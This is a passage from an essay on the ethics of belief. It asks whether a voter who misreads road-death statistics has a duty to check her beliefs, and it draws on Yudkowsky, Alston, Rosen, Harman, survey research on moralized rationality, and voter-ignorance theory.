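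The score also gives her a reason to be honest about how sure she is. If her evidence makes a claim 70 percent likely, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 0.7. Saying either 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25. In general, if the evidence supports a probability *q* and she states *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term depends only on how uncertain the matter is, and the first is zero when she states the probability the evidence supports.

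This partly answers James's complaint that people could avoid error by having no opinions. Someone who gives every claim a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 each time. That is better than Mara's 0.81, but far worse than the 0.01 she would get if she learned enough to give the false claim a probability of 0.1. Ignorance therefore worsens her score on this measure, unless she refuses to give any probability.

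A single score is still a poor test of whether someone has done her duty. Suppose Mara starts at 0.5, carefully reads the misprinted table and moves to 0.9. Her score worsens from 0.25 to 0.81, although she did nothing wrong. A duty to lower one's actual score would have the same fault as Oderberg's duty to believe only the truth. The sensible duty is to do what can be expected to lower the score, which means looking for evidence and following it.

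The score also doesn't measure harm. Moving from 0.9 to 0.6 improves Mara's score a lot, but she would probably still vote the same way. Moving from 0.55 to 0.45 lowers her score only from about 0.30 to 0.20, but it might change her vote. And because the score treats all questions alike, she could improve her average by studying football results. If the duty is meant to protect other people, it has to give more weight to the questions that affect them.

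### Yudkowsky's doubts about duty

In *Why Truth?*, Yudkowsky describes three motives for wanting true beliefs. People might think that seeking truth is noble or a duty, they might be curious, or they might need a particular truth for a practical purpose, such as building an aeroplane or finding out whether the shop has chocolate milk. Practical people ask the questions most likely to change an important choice, while curious people ask the most intriguing ones.

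Yudkowsky is suspicious of the moral motive, although he says he does not reject the moral ideal. He thinks people who regard rationality as a duty learn it as a code of manners, which can include bad habits. His example is Spock, the science officer in *Star Trek*, who seems rational because he stays calm whatever happens but has terrible judgement. Spock announces that the ship has a 2.234 percent chance of surviving, yet it survives nine times out of ten. His average Brier score on those forecasts would be about 0.86, while a crew member who always said "fifty-fifty" would score 0.25 (lower is better).

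The more serious worry is how people respond to their mistakes. If they think of rationality as a duty, Yudkowsky writes, they "indignantly protest that they acted with propriety" instead of learning from the error. When a friend points to the column headings, Mara might reply that she looked up official figures, which is more than most voters do. That is true, but the headings still show that she is wrong. Someone with a practical aim has a harder time making this excuse, because a badly designed aeroplane will crash even if its designer behaved properly.

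This is a good reason to be careful about motives, but it is not an argument against the duty. Parents have a duty to feed their children, and it is better if they do it out of love. In the same way, Mara might owe it to other people to check the table even if she would check it more carefully out of curiosity. Yudkowsky also admits that curiosity may not last long enough for people to verify an answer once the mystery has gone, and that for most of history, stories about gods and heroes satisfied it just as well as science. He thinks people who want to reason better need some explicit rules, which will look rather like norms of propriety. He wants all three motives, with curiosity as the most basic.

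His two preferred motives, practical value and curiosity, are weakest on public matters. Mara's vote is unlikely to decide the result, so the truth about speed limits has little practical value to her. If her side wins, she won't be able to tell which deaths the faster roads caused, so she doesn't get the feedback an aeroplane designer gets. Few people are curious about tables of road deaths. Yet if millions of voters are careless for these reasons, many people may die. Despite its faults, a sense of duty may be the only thing that makes Mara read the headings.

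### Whose business is it?

Yudkowsky sounds much more like a moralist in *Your Rationality Is My Business*. After he called lotteries a waste of hope, some readers asked what right he had to criticize other people's choices. He answers that he is entitled to care about what human civilization becomes, and that he wants people to get better at pursuing truth. He writes that the story of humankind gets a little darker whenever someone turns away from the truth, though private self-deception does less damage than public lies.

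He knows this idea is dangerous, because priests have burned people for thinking the wrong things. He answers by separating judgement from punishment. If Susie says something wrong, he will argue against it, but he will not burn her or use violence or regulation to stop her from talking.

Yudkowsky mainly defends his own right to argue, which does not show that the person he argues with has a duty to be rational. A reader can tell a novelist that his book is dull without accusing him of wronging anyone. To derive a duty to think well from the right to criticize, Yudkowsky would have to rely on the claim that every turn away from the truth darkens the human story. That is close to Clifford's claim that no belief is without effect, and it has the same weakness, because very small harms are often permissible.

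There are also many possible responses between arguing with Susie and burning her. Her neighbours could shun her, or her employer could fire her. If she had falsely accused someone of a crime, the victim could sue her. Yudkowsky was probably thinking of heretics rather than libel when he objected to regulation. Taken literally, though, his objection might rule out the damages that Greenmoss Builders won over a false credit report about the company, and that would be hard to defend.

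The two essays are in some tension. In *Why Truth?*, Yudkowsky notes that people who feel a duty to look behind the curtain are more likely to think others should look too and to castigate those who refuse. In the later essay, he cares very much whether others look. A commenter under *Why Truth?* objects that anyone who publishes articles urging everyone to be rational seems to have a moral motive. The commenter has a point, because curiosity can explain why Yudkowsky looks behind the curtain himself, but not why he is sad when a stranger refuses to.

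Another commenter suggests avoiding this problem by placing moral value on some result and treating rationality as a tool for achieving it. Mara would then care about checking the table because she cares about people dying on the roads. This version is less open to the complaint about propriety, because if she helped the wrong side win, she would have failed by her own standard, however good her manners. A third commenter proposes that learning about biases may be a duty for some people and not for others, and that those who are fit to learn about them should keep the knowledge from everyone else, since it can hurt people. This is a bad idea for public matters because the guardians would have false beliefs too, and nobody outside the group would be able to correct them.

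### An ethical imperative to be right

*We prosecute CEOs for failing to do due diligence*, a later LessWrong post, makes a more direct case for a duty. It grew out of a Facebook argument with someone who thought an idea could be "right" for one person and not for another. The post defines a right idea as one that explains and predicts things well, and argues that people have an ethical imperative to be as right as possible. On this view, if one idea predicts a harmful side effect and another does not, a person who consciously picks the second because she likes it better is choosing to put others at risk.

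One example is Sally, who decides that skipping a travel vaccination is "right for her". She thinks only she could suffer, but she could bring a disease home to Australia and infect others. Another is Josephine, an Australian senator who believes in heaven because the belief comforts her. When she votes on whether to bomb an Afghan village, she worries less about stray bombs because she thinks innocent victims will go to heaven.

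The examples are effective, but the argument covers fewer people than it seems to, because it applies only to someone who *consciously* chooses the less accurate idea. Sally might do that, but Mara does not, since she thought she was reading the table correctly. The comparison with a chief executive is limited in a similar way. An executive who refuses to prepare for a change of government because she likes the current one fails the stockholders who entrusted her with their money. A senator and a parent have comparable responsibilities. An ordinary voter shares in a decision that affects others, but nobody has given her the job of studying road safety.

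The post also concludes that people should try to be as right as possible as often as possible. Its examples support a more modest conclusion, because Sally only needed to listen to her doctor. The post criticizes Josephine for forgetting not to use her comforting assumption outside her own head, which suggests that it might have been harmless if she had kept it there. Clifford would reply that such beliefs end up affecting what people do, and Josephine's vote is a fair example.

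Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can offer a different defense of truth-seeking as a principle. Someone whose beliefs are badly wrong cannot tell whether her efforts do any good, so all her other aims depend on reasonably accurate beliefs. On this view, Mara should check the table because she has set out to save lives. The argument is weaker for someone without such an aim, unless she has a duty to adopt one.

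### What people who moralize rationality are like

Yudkowsky supported his suspicion of moral motives with an invented example rather than data. In *Moralized Rationality*, Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016) developed a nine-item questionnaire to measure how far people see reliance on logic and evidence as a moral virtue. Respondents say whether they agree with statements such as "It is immoral to hold irrational beliefs." A separate set of questions measures how important being rational is to people personally.

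Most participants wanted to be rational, but many did not think of it as a moral matter. Across the studies, average scores were about 5.7 out of 7 for the personal importance of being rational and about 3.7 for the moral scale, and the two were only modestly correlated.

In one experiment, 579 Americans read about a man who acted for either a rational or an irrational reason. In one pair of stories, he bought shares either after studying the facts or because of astrology. In another, he took either regular or homeopathic medicine. All four of these stories ended well. A third pair contrasted belief in evolution with belief in the biblical creation. In another experiment, 253 people read about a doctor who advised a devout patient to pray. Half read that he expected prayer to work as a placebo, and half that he believed God answers prayers.

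The table compares people who scored one standard deviation above and below the average on the moral scale. All ratings run from 1 to 7.

| | High scorers, rational reason | High scorers, irrational reason | Low scorers, rational reason | Low scorers, irrational reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How moral the man's act was | 5.88 | 4.74 | 5.72 | 5.45 |
| How much he was to blame | 2.23 | 3.97 | 2.60 | 3.41 |
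| Desire to punish the doctor | 2.22 | 3.96 | 2.02 | 2.28 |

High scorers also became less willing to have the irrational man as a neighbour, colleague or friend. The doctor in the prayer story gives the same advice in both versions, so high scorers wanted to punish him for the belief behind it. Clifford makes the same kind of judgement when he condemns the shipowner even though his ship arrives safely. High scorers' desire for punishment still averaged only about the midpoint of the scale.

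These results support Yudkowsky's remark that people who see rationality as a duty tend to castigate others, but they do not test his worry that such people fail to learn from their own mistakes. Ståhl and colleagues suggest that people who moralize rationality might instead be more willing to change their minds when the evidence changes, because their conviction is about a method. Most moral convictions are about a conclusion, such as a view on abortion, which makes people reluctant to give it up. The researchers had not yet tested their suggestion when they published.

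Their other data are mixed. In a sample of fewer than 200 people, those who moralized rationality were slightly less likely to believe in things like astrology and psychics (a correlation of −0.18). The correlation was a little stronger, at −0.25, for those who considered rationality personally important. That fits Yudkowsky's view that people can care about evidence without treating it as a duty, although the difference is too small to settle the question. But people who said rationality was personally important to them were also more prone to flattering self-deception, while those who moralized it were not. *Epistemic Rationality* reports two further studies in which reasoning skill made people sceptical of unfounded beliefs only if they also valued basing their beliefs on logic and evidence, which people can do without thinking that everyone else is obliged to.

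### Does moralizing rationality backfire?

Ståhl hoped that a culture that treated rationality as a virtue would improve politics. In *Reliance on reason, evidence* (2016), a news item about the research, he predicts that politicians in such a culture would think twice before making unfounded claims, because people would see such claims as immoral.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Moralizing rationality... is associated with more sharing of hostile and false political headlines*, Antoine Marie describes three surveys that he and Michael Bang Petersen ran with 4,800 Americans. People who moralized rationality more strongly were more willing to share news attacking the other political party, including stories the researchers knew were false. Marie thinks this is often about status, because people who like to assert themselves in political arguments also like to believe they speak for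 reason and the facts.

The link was weak, though. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the moral scale were only 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations more willing to share false attacks on the other side, and much of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for status-seeking. In two of the surveys, people who moralized rationality were also more willing to share neutral, true stories about animals, so some of them may just like sharing things. In the one survey that asked about belief, they were no more likely than others to believe the false attacks.

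Marie does not claim that everyone who moralizes rationality is seeking status, and a reader of his post also distinguishes a sincere commitment to evidence from a show of one. Surveys like these also can't show which attitude causes which behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to persuade a random half of their participants that rationality is a moral duty, then compare how the two halves handle evidence. The surveys do make it harder to believe Ståhl's prediction that moralizing rationality will discourage unfounded claims. People who scored high on intellectual humility, roughly an awareness that one's intuitions may be mistaken, were less likely both to share the false attacks and to believe them. That suggests the duty is safer when people apply it mainly to their own mistakes, although this finding is also a correlation.

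### When morality favours a biased belief

Treating belief as a moral matter could also go wrong if people conclude that morality sometimes requires them to ignore the evidence. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, gave each of 839 American adults one of six stories in which a moral consideration conflicted with the evidence. In one, Adam hears that campus police have found cocaine in the room of his childhood friend John. John has the room to himself and people have seen him with drug dealers, but he asks Adam to trust him.

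Participants first estimated what an impartial artificial intelligence would conclude from everything Adam knew, then said what Adam ought to believe. Across all six stories, they gave the morally preferable answer an average probability of 31 percent for the impartial estimate and 41 percent for what the person ought to believe. Just over half recommended a more optimistic belief than the one they considered most accurate. About 17 percent of all participants recommended a belief beyond the range they had said the evidence allowed.

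The size of the effect depended on the story. In the story about John's innocence, the figure rose only from 39 to 44 percent. In one about a newly married man who learns that 70 percent of marriages like his end in divorce, it rose from 49 to 68 percent. In one about whether a woman at a medical practice was a surgeon or a nurse, it hardly changed.

In a second study, 1,021 people judged beliefs that characters had already formed. In one of four stories, Adam believes that John is innocent because he is loyal to him, while a former friend believes it because she would rather not think that anyone gets involved with drugs. Across the stories, participants rated the optimistic belief as more justified when the character had a moral reason for it than when the character did not (5.02 versus 4.34 out of 7). They also rated it as better supported by the evidence, though the evidence was the same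 in both cases.

Cusimano warned in PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial* that the studies show only what people think is right, not that anyone reasons this way. A follow-up, Cusimano and Lombrozo's *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023), looked at people's own beliefs. It found that people often know when they are being biased for moral reasons and approve of it, which challenges the usual assumption that people are blind to their own biases.

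The story about John resembles many public accusations, though none of the six stories was about a policy. A supporter who hears that a politician in her own party has taken bribes may feel that loyalty requires her to believe he is innocent. If so, telling her that belief is a moral matter will not help, because she already thinks so. She needs to hear that she also owes it to the people he may have robbed to look at the evidence.

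## Whether people can be obliged to change beliefs they do not control

The politician's loyal supporter can read the evidence about the bribes if someone tells her that she ought to. It is less clear that she can stop believing in his innocence. In 1988, the American philosopher William Alston argued that people have too little control over their beliefs for duties to apply to them. In its simplest form, the argument runs:

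1. A person can have a duty to hold or give up a belief only if she has voluntary control over whether she holds it.
2. People do not have voluntary control over their beliefs.
3. So nobody has a duty to hold or give up a belief.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The first premise applies the principle that "ought" implies "can". For example, a doctor cannot have a duty to be in two hospitals at once. Alston supported the second premise with a thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) quotes ("doxastic" means related to belief). He asked his readers whether they could immediately start believing that the United States is still a British colony if someone offered them $500 million. He was sure he could not, and he doubted that anyone could.

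Carl Ginet describes a juror who has inconclusive evidence and decides to believe that the defendant is guilty. Alston thought people in such cases have either found one side more convincing, which is not a choice, or decided to act as if something were true. The juror may have decided only how to vote.

Wrenn denies that there are purely epistemic duties, but he does not rely on this argument, because he has no settled opinion about voluntary control. He compares epistemic duties to supposed "parental duties" that come from the biological fact of parenthood. If a child needs a doctor, morality already requires the parents to find one, so a separate parental duty would add nothing. Similarly, he thinks people already have a moral duty to follow their evidence, because they rely on each other for accurate information. On his view, then, people still have duties about belief, and Alston's argument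 applies to these too, because a moral duty to believe something requires as much control as an epistemic one.

### Control over inquiry

Alston distinguished four kinds of control, and Mara has more of some than of others.

| Kind of control | Ordinary example | Mara's belief about speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Picturing a pink elephant | She cannot drop the belief just by deciding to. |
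| Immediate, through a simple act | Turning on a light | She can look at the headings, which will probably change her mind. |
| Long-range | Getting fit for a marathon | She could read only one side for months, though it might not convince her. |
| Influence, without aiming at a particular belief | Visiting relatives who have different politics | She can get into the habit of reading headings. |

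Alston would say that looking at the headings lets Mara control whether she finds out, but not what she then believes. That is true, but a duty of inquiry requires only the first kind of control. John Locke drew a similar distinction in the seventeenth century. He argued for religious toleration partly on the ground that nobody can believe something on a magistrate's orders, but he also thought people can direct their attention, gather evidence and decide to reflect.

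Altschul (2014), in *Epistemic Deontologism and Role-Oughts*, accepts both of Alston's premises and builds his view on this kind of control. When a mother tells her son Timmy to go to sleep, she can fairly expect him only to get into bed, turn out the light and close his eyes. If he does all this and still lies awake all night, he has not disobeyed her. Altschul thinks that duties about belief are likewise duties to do what usually leads to good beliefs. Some of these actions are mental. In his example, Sam is deciding whether to believe a claim about a person she hates, and she wishes the claim were true. She cannot choose which reasons she finds convincing, but she can choose whether to go through them before she reaches a conclusion.

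Alston rejected a version of this idea on which a belief is unjustified if the person would not have held it without some earlier failure, such as not looking for evidence. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, explains his objection that someone can meet all her duties and still form a belief in a way that is unlikely to lead to the truth. His objection is about what makes a belief justified, so it does not affect what Mara owes other voters. She can owe it to them to look at the headings even if looking would not guarantee her a justified belief.

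If Altschul is right, the duty to revise becomes a duty to face the evidence and think about it. For Mara the difference is small, since her belief will change once she reads the headings. It is larger for a mother in one of Altschul's examples, whose son has been missing for weeks. A competent detective tells her the boy is dead, but her hope is so strong that she cannot accept it. On Altschul's view, she has not failed in any duty if she has listened to the detective and thought about what he told her, and that seems right. It is harder to excuse a minister who has read every report on a cracked dam and still cannot believe it is dangerous. But he can order the evacuation that people living below the dam need without believing it is necessary.

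### Roles and responsiveness to reasons

Richard Feldman (2008) instead rejects the first premise. He argues that some judgements about what people ought to believe are true even though people lack the control over their beliefs that they have over ordinary actions. In his view, some obligations come with a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, and those who are unable to do so still have that obligation and are bad teachers. Feldman holds that everyone has the role of believer, and that believers ought to follow their evidence.

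Altschul objects that people choose to become teachers, but nobody chooses to be a believer. Feldman answers that nobody chooses to be an eater either, yet people still ought to eat in certain ways, such as chewing before swallowing. Altschul then imagines Toothless Mortimer, a wedding guest with a steak in front of him. Telling Mortimer that he ought to chew would be insulting, and the obvious reason is that he can't. So the example seems to support the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Feldman wanted to reject.

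Even if Feldman can answer this, his view does not give Mara a moral duty. He distinguishes obligations that come with a role from obligations that people deserve blame for breaking, and he thinks nobody has the second kind about what to believe. On his view, Mara is at most bad at being a believer, as someone might be bad at riding a bicycle. Showing that she wrongs anyone would take a further argument.

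Other philosophers reject the second premise by arguing that Alston had the wrong idea of control. Sharon Ryan describes a driver who sees a mother and child walking along the road. The driver could not run them over even for a million dollars, but she drives past them freely. If that is right, being unable to believe something absurd for money does not show that beliefs are unfree. Conor McHugh does not call beliefs voluntary, but he compares them to intentions, which people are free to revise when they see reasons to. By this standard, Mara has the control she needs if she would change her mind when shown the headings.

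This reply has the advantage of still treating the duty to revise as a duty about belief itself. The Harvard handout adds a reason to doubt Alston's use of "can". If a person can have a duty to do something only when she can do it voluntarily, it seems that the same holds for having a reason to do it. If beliefs are involuntary, then nobody has a reason to believe anything, including Alston's conclusion.

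Suppose a man has decided that his neighbour is a thief, and no evidence affects him any more. If people are responsible only for beliefs that respond to reasons, his stubbornness seems to excuse him. A defender of this view could reply that he still has the general ability to respond to evidence, since he changes his mind about train times like anyone else. Rik Peels raises a different objection to the view, arguing that we would not hold a person responsible for beliefs that respond perfectly to reasons if she had no way to gather evidence or become a more careful thinker. On his view, people are responsible for their influence over their beliefs, so the duty is again one of inquiry.

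In studies by Turri, Rose and Buckwalter, most non-philosophers said that people can choose what to believe. But Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt found that people also call a belief "chosen" when someone plainly acquired it by indirect means, so these answers do not show that people can believe things just by deciding to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a finding by Cusimano and Goodwin that people think others are better able than they are to change their beliefs at will. People annoyed with Mara may therefore overestimate how easily she could change her mind.

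### False beliefs look true

Even if Mara has enough control over her beliefs, she cannot directly follow the instruction "correct your false beliefs", because her false beliefs look true to her.

Even so, the duty could still be real. Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, describes Anne, who poisons her sick husband Bert by giving him what she has every reason to believe is a cure. Anne could not have used the rule "don't poison your husband" to avoid the mistake, but Harman thinks she broke it and did something wrong without deserving blame. Oderberg could say the same about Mara and the duty to believe only the truth. But a rule like that can only be used to judge Mara afterwards, and a duty meant to guide her has to start from something she can notice.

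One such trigger is a credible challenge. If a friend who has read the table tells Mara that she has reversed the years, she has a reason to look again, even though her belief still seems true to her. A stranger who just calls her an idiot gives her much less reason to look again.

A conflict between sources is another. If a newspaper reports that deaths fell in the same districts over the same years, Mara can see that at least one source is wrong without knowing which.

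A convenient conclusion can also be the trigger. If Mara enjoys driving fast, she has a motive to accept a table that seems to show that lower limits kill people. Harman discusses what philosophers call motivated ignorance, where someone holds a belief because she wants it to be true or does not want to face its being false. Mara's motive suggests that she may have looked less carefully than usual, though it is not evidence that her belief is false. She can test this by asking whether she would have accepted the opposite result as quickly.

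The setting can give a person reason to check a belief before anyone challenges it. Brian Weatherson describes Mark, who sees a carton in the fridge while writing a shopping list and concludes that there is orange juice. The carton is empty. Nothing about it looked suspicious, but Mark scolds himself because he knew that people in his student house often put empty cartons back. Weatherson uses the case to argue that many beliefs are voluntary, since Mark could have stopped to consider that the carton might be empty. Mara would have had the same reason to check if she had found her table on a website that often mislabels its charts.

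However, triggers depend on a person's surroundings. If all of Mara's friends already oppose lower limits, nobody may ever challenge her. She can also deliberately avoid triggers. In Altschul's example, a teenager named Ellie has parents who let her see a horror film on condition that she doesn't see the violent parts. Ellie cannot choose what she sees while her eyes are on the screen, but she can look at her lap or walk out to the lobby. Someone who mutes every critic uses the same kind of control to avoid evidence. So a duty to respond to triggers needs to include a duty not to hide from them, or people could escape it by making sure they never hear an objection.

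### Searching without a trigger

Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that people should look for errors even when nothing warns them of any. He is concerned with serious, large-scale wrongdoing that a whole society fails to recognize. His first argument is that nearly every other society has had terrible moral blind spots, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people.

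His other argument is about probability. Suppose we consider fifteen independent questions, such as prisons, world poverty and the treatment of animals, and are 95 percent confident on each that our practices are not catastrophically wrong. The probability that we are right about all fifteen is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 percent. So it is more likely than not that at least one of the practices is catastrophically wrong, although we are confident about each.

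The figure depends on the questions being independent. If the fifteen answers were either all right or all wrong, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 5 percent. If no two catastrophes could occur together, it would be 15 times 5, or 75 percent. Williams points out that many of them exclude each other, since a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks a full list would have far more than fifteen items. His argument therefore does not depend on exact numbers, but it does depend on the possible mistakes being reasonably separate. They might not be separate in a society that took all its moral views from one authority, since it might be right about everything or wrong about nearly everything.

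People who know that there is probably an error somewhere may still not know where to look. They also can't play safe on every question, because a country can fight too many foreign wars or too few. Williams concludes that society should prepare to find and correct mistakes in general, by treating progress in ethics and science as urgent, helping good ideas to spread and avoiding laws that are hard to change. He suggests writing expiry dates into laws, so that a policy ends unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it. If the new speed limits had an expiry date, a mistake like Mara's would do less lasting damage.

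He also contemplates much greater sacrifices, such as giving up some privacy so that researchers can collect more data. He admits that these could themselves be serious mistakes. Most of his recommendations are for institutions, so his argument gives less guidance to a single voter. It still gives Mara a reason to check some of her confident opinions even when nothing seems wrong with them, just as tax authorities audit a few returns at random. How much of this is reasonable for someone with a job and a family is a separate question.

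### Blame for not having looked

Suppose Mara skips the headings on Monday and votes on Thursday. On Thursday she is sincerely trying to save lives, so if she deserves blame for her vote, it must be because of what she did on Monday. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) examines cases like this. Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting" act, because it leaves the person in the dark, and the later one an unwitting wrongful act. She compares three positions on the later act. Conservatives hold that culpable ignorance does not excuse it, Moderates that it partly does, and Liberals that it fully does. On the Liberal view, Mara deserves blame for skipping the headings but not for her vote.

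Liberals and Conservatives disagree about how Mara compares with another voter, Nora, who skips the headings of a different table. Nora correctly assumes that the earlier year is on the left, so she votes as she would have if she had checked. She was as careless as Mara but luckier. A Liberal blames them equally, while a Conservative blames Mara for her wrongful vote as well as her carelessness, and has to explain why luck should make that difference.

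Holly Smith originally concluded that Conservatives and Moderates could defend their positions only by accepting moral luck, the view that luck affects how much blame a person deserves. She now thinks that neither moral luck nor any other argument fully supports them. Harman, by contrast, accepts moral luck. In her example, two men each drink one glass too many and drive, and the one who kills a child is more blameworthy than the one who meets nobody.

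The Liberal view is less lenient than it sounds, because skipping the headings can be seriously wrong. If Mara knows that she is about to describe the table to a million listeners, she can see on Monday that a mistake could affect many people. A Liberal can then blame her heavily for her carelessness, even if she turns out to be right.

### Did Mara know that she should have checked?

All three positions assume that Mara was to blame for skipping the headings. The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that such blame is much harder to establish than people suppose. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, starts from the principle that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for the ignorance. He applies this to ignorance of right and wrong as well as of facts.

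The principle leads to a regress. Mara voted wrongly because she did not know what the table showed, so she is to blame for the vote only if she is to blame for not knowing. She did not know because she skipped the headings. But if it never occurred to her that she ought to read them, she skipped them out of ignorance too, and we have to ask whether she was to blame for that ignorance. Perhaps she never learned to be careful with tables, and never realized that she ought to. As *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009) explains, she is to blame only if at some point she did wrong in full knowledge that it was wrong. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement in this way akratic. Rosen adds that we can rarely be confident that a wrongdoer acted akratically.

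Three versions of Mara illustrate Rosen's argument. In the first, she glances at the table and does not think to check it. By Rosen's argument, she is blameless unless she knowingly did something wrong earlier that made her so careless. In the second, she is to blame because she thinks, "I really ought to read the headings before I vote, but it's late," and goes to bed. In the third, she thinks that checking is a job for journalists and sincerely but mistakenly believes that voters owe nobody any care. By Rosen's argument, she is blameless here too, unless she is to blame for holding that belief.

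The third verdict is the hardest to accept. Bjornsson, in *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, describes a similar character, Wrongheaded Vera. She knows there might be a vase outside a museum door, but thinks she is entitled to risk damaging it because it shouldn't be her problem if the museum puts fragile things there. Vera seems blameworthy because her view is so self-serving. But if blame always requires an akratic act, she is to blame only if she earlier took what she believed was an unjustifiable risk of reaching the wrong moral conclusion, which few people ever do.

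FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, replies that people can be to blame for their ignorance even if they never acted against their own better judgment. He holds that a person is to blame if she had the ability and opportunity to know better but missed the chance by exercising a vice. If Mara skipped the headings because she is too arrogant to think she could misread a table, she is to blame even if she has never noticed her arrogance. FitzPatrick's view is closer than Rosen's to how people usually judge each other. It also avoids Rosen's odd result that someone who never thinks about her duties is safer from blame than someone who worries about them and sometimes fails.

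The regress also has less force when a person is unsure. Harman describes Carla, who spoons something into Daniel's coffee, thinking it equally likely to be sugar or poison. It kills him. Carla did not know she was poisoning him, but she knew there was a 50 percent chance that she was, and that taking that risk was wrong. Similarly, if Mara realizes she never read the headings and goes on the air anyway, she knows she may be misleading people. Clifford's shipowner, who had doubts and talked himself out of them, resembles Carla more than Mara does when she is merely hasty.

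Rosen's argument is about blame and does not affect duties. Even if he is right about all three Maras, each may still have had a duty to read the headings.

### False moral beliefs

Rosen treats ignorance about right and wrong like ignorance about facts, which Elizabeth Harman thinks is a mistake. In one case, Anne poisons Bert by mistake and is blameless. This could be because she did not know that she was giving him poison, or because she did not know that she was doing something wrong. Rosen's view depends on the second explanation. Harman argues that the first is enough, so cases like Anne's give no reason to think that moral ignorance excuses anyone.

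Harman then considers a man who knows all the relevant facts. He belongs to a Mafia family and kills a shopkeeper who refuses to pay for "protection". He has thought about morality a reasonable amount, and he sincerely believes that loyalty to his family makes the killing right. Harman thinks he is plainly blameworthy, because he knows that he is killing an innocent man for money and this does not trouble him enough. She argues that people deserve blame when they act from too little concern for the things that matter morally, such as other people's lives. People who act without knowing the facts may still care enough about these things, but those who know the facts and go ahead usually do not.

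Mara has the concern she should have, since she thinks she is voting to prevent deaths. She probably believes it would be wrong to vote for lower limits. That moral belief is false only because it rests on her factual mistake, and Harman does not blame people for such beliefs if the mistake is innocent. So on Harman's view, whether Mara deserves blame depends on whether she managed her beliefs responsibly. Unlike Rosen, Harman allows that Mara might deserve blame for failing to check even if she did not realize she should.

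Suppose that Mara reads the headings correctly and knows that lower limits save lives. She votes against them anyway, because most of the dead are poor people walking along the road, and she sincerely thinks their lives matter less than her journey time. People can reasonably accept some risk in exchange for faster travel, but not for her reason. Rosen would excuse her unless she is to blame for her moral view. Harman would blame her for both the vote and the view, which is itself a failure of concern for the people on the road.

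One objection to Harman is that people do not choose the community that teaches them their morals. She accepts that this is bad luck, but thinks that people can be unlucky enough to become bad and still deserve blame for what they do. Another objection is that it must be worse to do wrong knowingly. Harman answers with an example of two men who campaign against same-sex marriage. Kurt believes that it is immoral. Louis thinks that same-sex couples should have the right to marry, but he works for whoever pays him most. She argues that Mark, a gay man who cannot marry because of them, can resent Kurt more because Kurt, unlike Louis, also looks down on his relationship.

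That comparison is less convincing than the Mafia case. Mark might just as easily resent Louis more, because Louis betrays people whose rights he recognizes. Evan Williams doubts that the difference between moral and factual mistakes matters so much. He compares two antisemites who support genocide, one because he thinks rejecting Jesus deserves death and the other because he believes in a Jewish conspiracy, and finds neither much guiltier than the other. Harman could reply that few people believe in such a conspiracy innocently. Hatred often makes people accept accusations on poor evidence, so a false factual belief can also show a lack of concern.

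The two kinds of mistake are also hard to separate when someone challenges a belief. In another of Harman's examples, Fred does not know what a red button does. A friend he trusts tells him that pressing it would be deeply wrong, and he believes her but presses it anyway. Harman points out that Fred could reasonably have inferred that the button might hurt someone. Similarly, if a friend Mara trusts tells her that voting against lower limits would be terrible, the friend may know something about road deaths that Mara does not, so Mara has a reason to look at the table again.

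## How much checking an ordinary citizen owes

Mara could recheck the table in a minute, but finding out how speed limits work across the whole country might take her weeks. Even if she votes based on a mistaken belief, her one vote will almost certainly not change the result, so it may seem that she doesn't owe anyone much checking.

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs gave the classic explanation of why many voters know little about politics. Learning about politics takes time, and a voter who does it gains almost nothing, because her vote is very unlikely to change who wins. Someone who cares only about her own interests will therefore stay uninformed, which economists call rational ignorance.

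Mara has gone further than that, since she is confident of something false. Bryan Caplan's theory of "rational irrationality", which Jason Brennan summarizes in *Polluting the Polls*, fits her better. Some beliefs are pleasant to hold. Someone who wrongly believes that the road is clear may die crossing it, and someone who is wrong about Toyotas buys a worse car. But someone who wrongly believes that import quotas help the economy suffers no extra harm from her own mistake, and may enjoy feeling patriotic. If enough people vote the same way, the harm falls on everyone.

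Caplan's evidence is that the public and economists disagree in consistent ways. In a 1996 American survey, the public thought "too many immigrants" was somewhere between a minor and a major reason the economy was not doing better, while economists thought it was no reason. As Brennan acknowledges, this disagreement could come from ignorance rather than from enjoying the belief. And probably few voters have ever estimated the chance that their vote will decide anything.

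Even if both theories correctly explain why people don't check their beliefs, they don't show that people have no duty to check. A factory owner saves money by not fitting a filter, but that doesn't excuse letting smoke drift over the next town.

### The expected cost of one false belief

Suppose that 300 million people live in Mara's country and that the vote is close enough to give her a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it. Suppose also that the worse outcome would cost each person $100 on average, counting deaths, injuries and lost time. Her false belief may not settle how she votes, so let it raise the chance that she votes for the worse side, rather than the better one, by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is then:

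(1 ÷ 10,000,000) × 300,000,000 × $100 × 0.05 = $150

Mara's own share of that is about one twenty-thousandth of a cent, which is why Downs's self-interested voter does not bother. The moral argument also includes the shares of the other 300 million people. Hot Air's *Why it can be rational to vote* (2018) uses the same population and $100 figure to argue that voting is worth the trouble.

Stating the harm in dollars makes it sound milder than it is, because a few people would die and most would lose nothing. At $10 million per life, the $30 billion at stake equals 3,000 deaths. The expected harm is then about one death for every 67,000 voters who make Mara's mistake.

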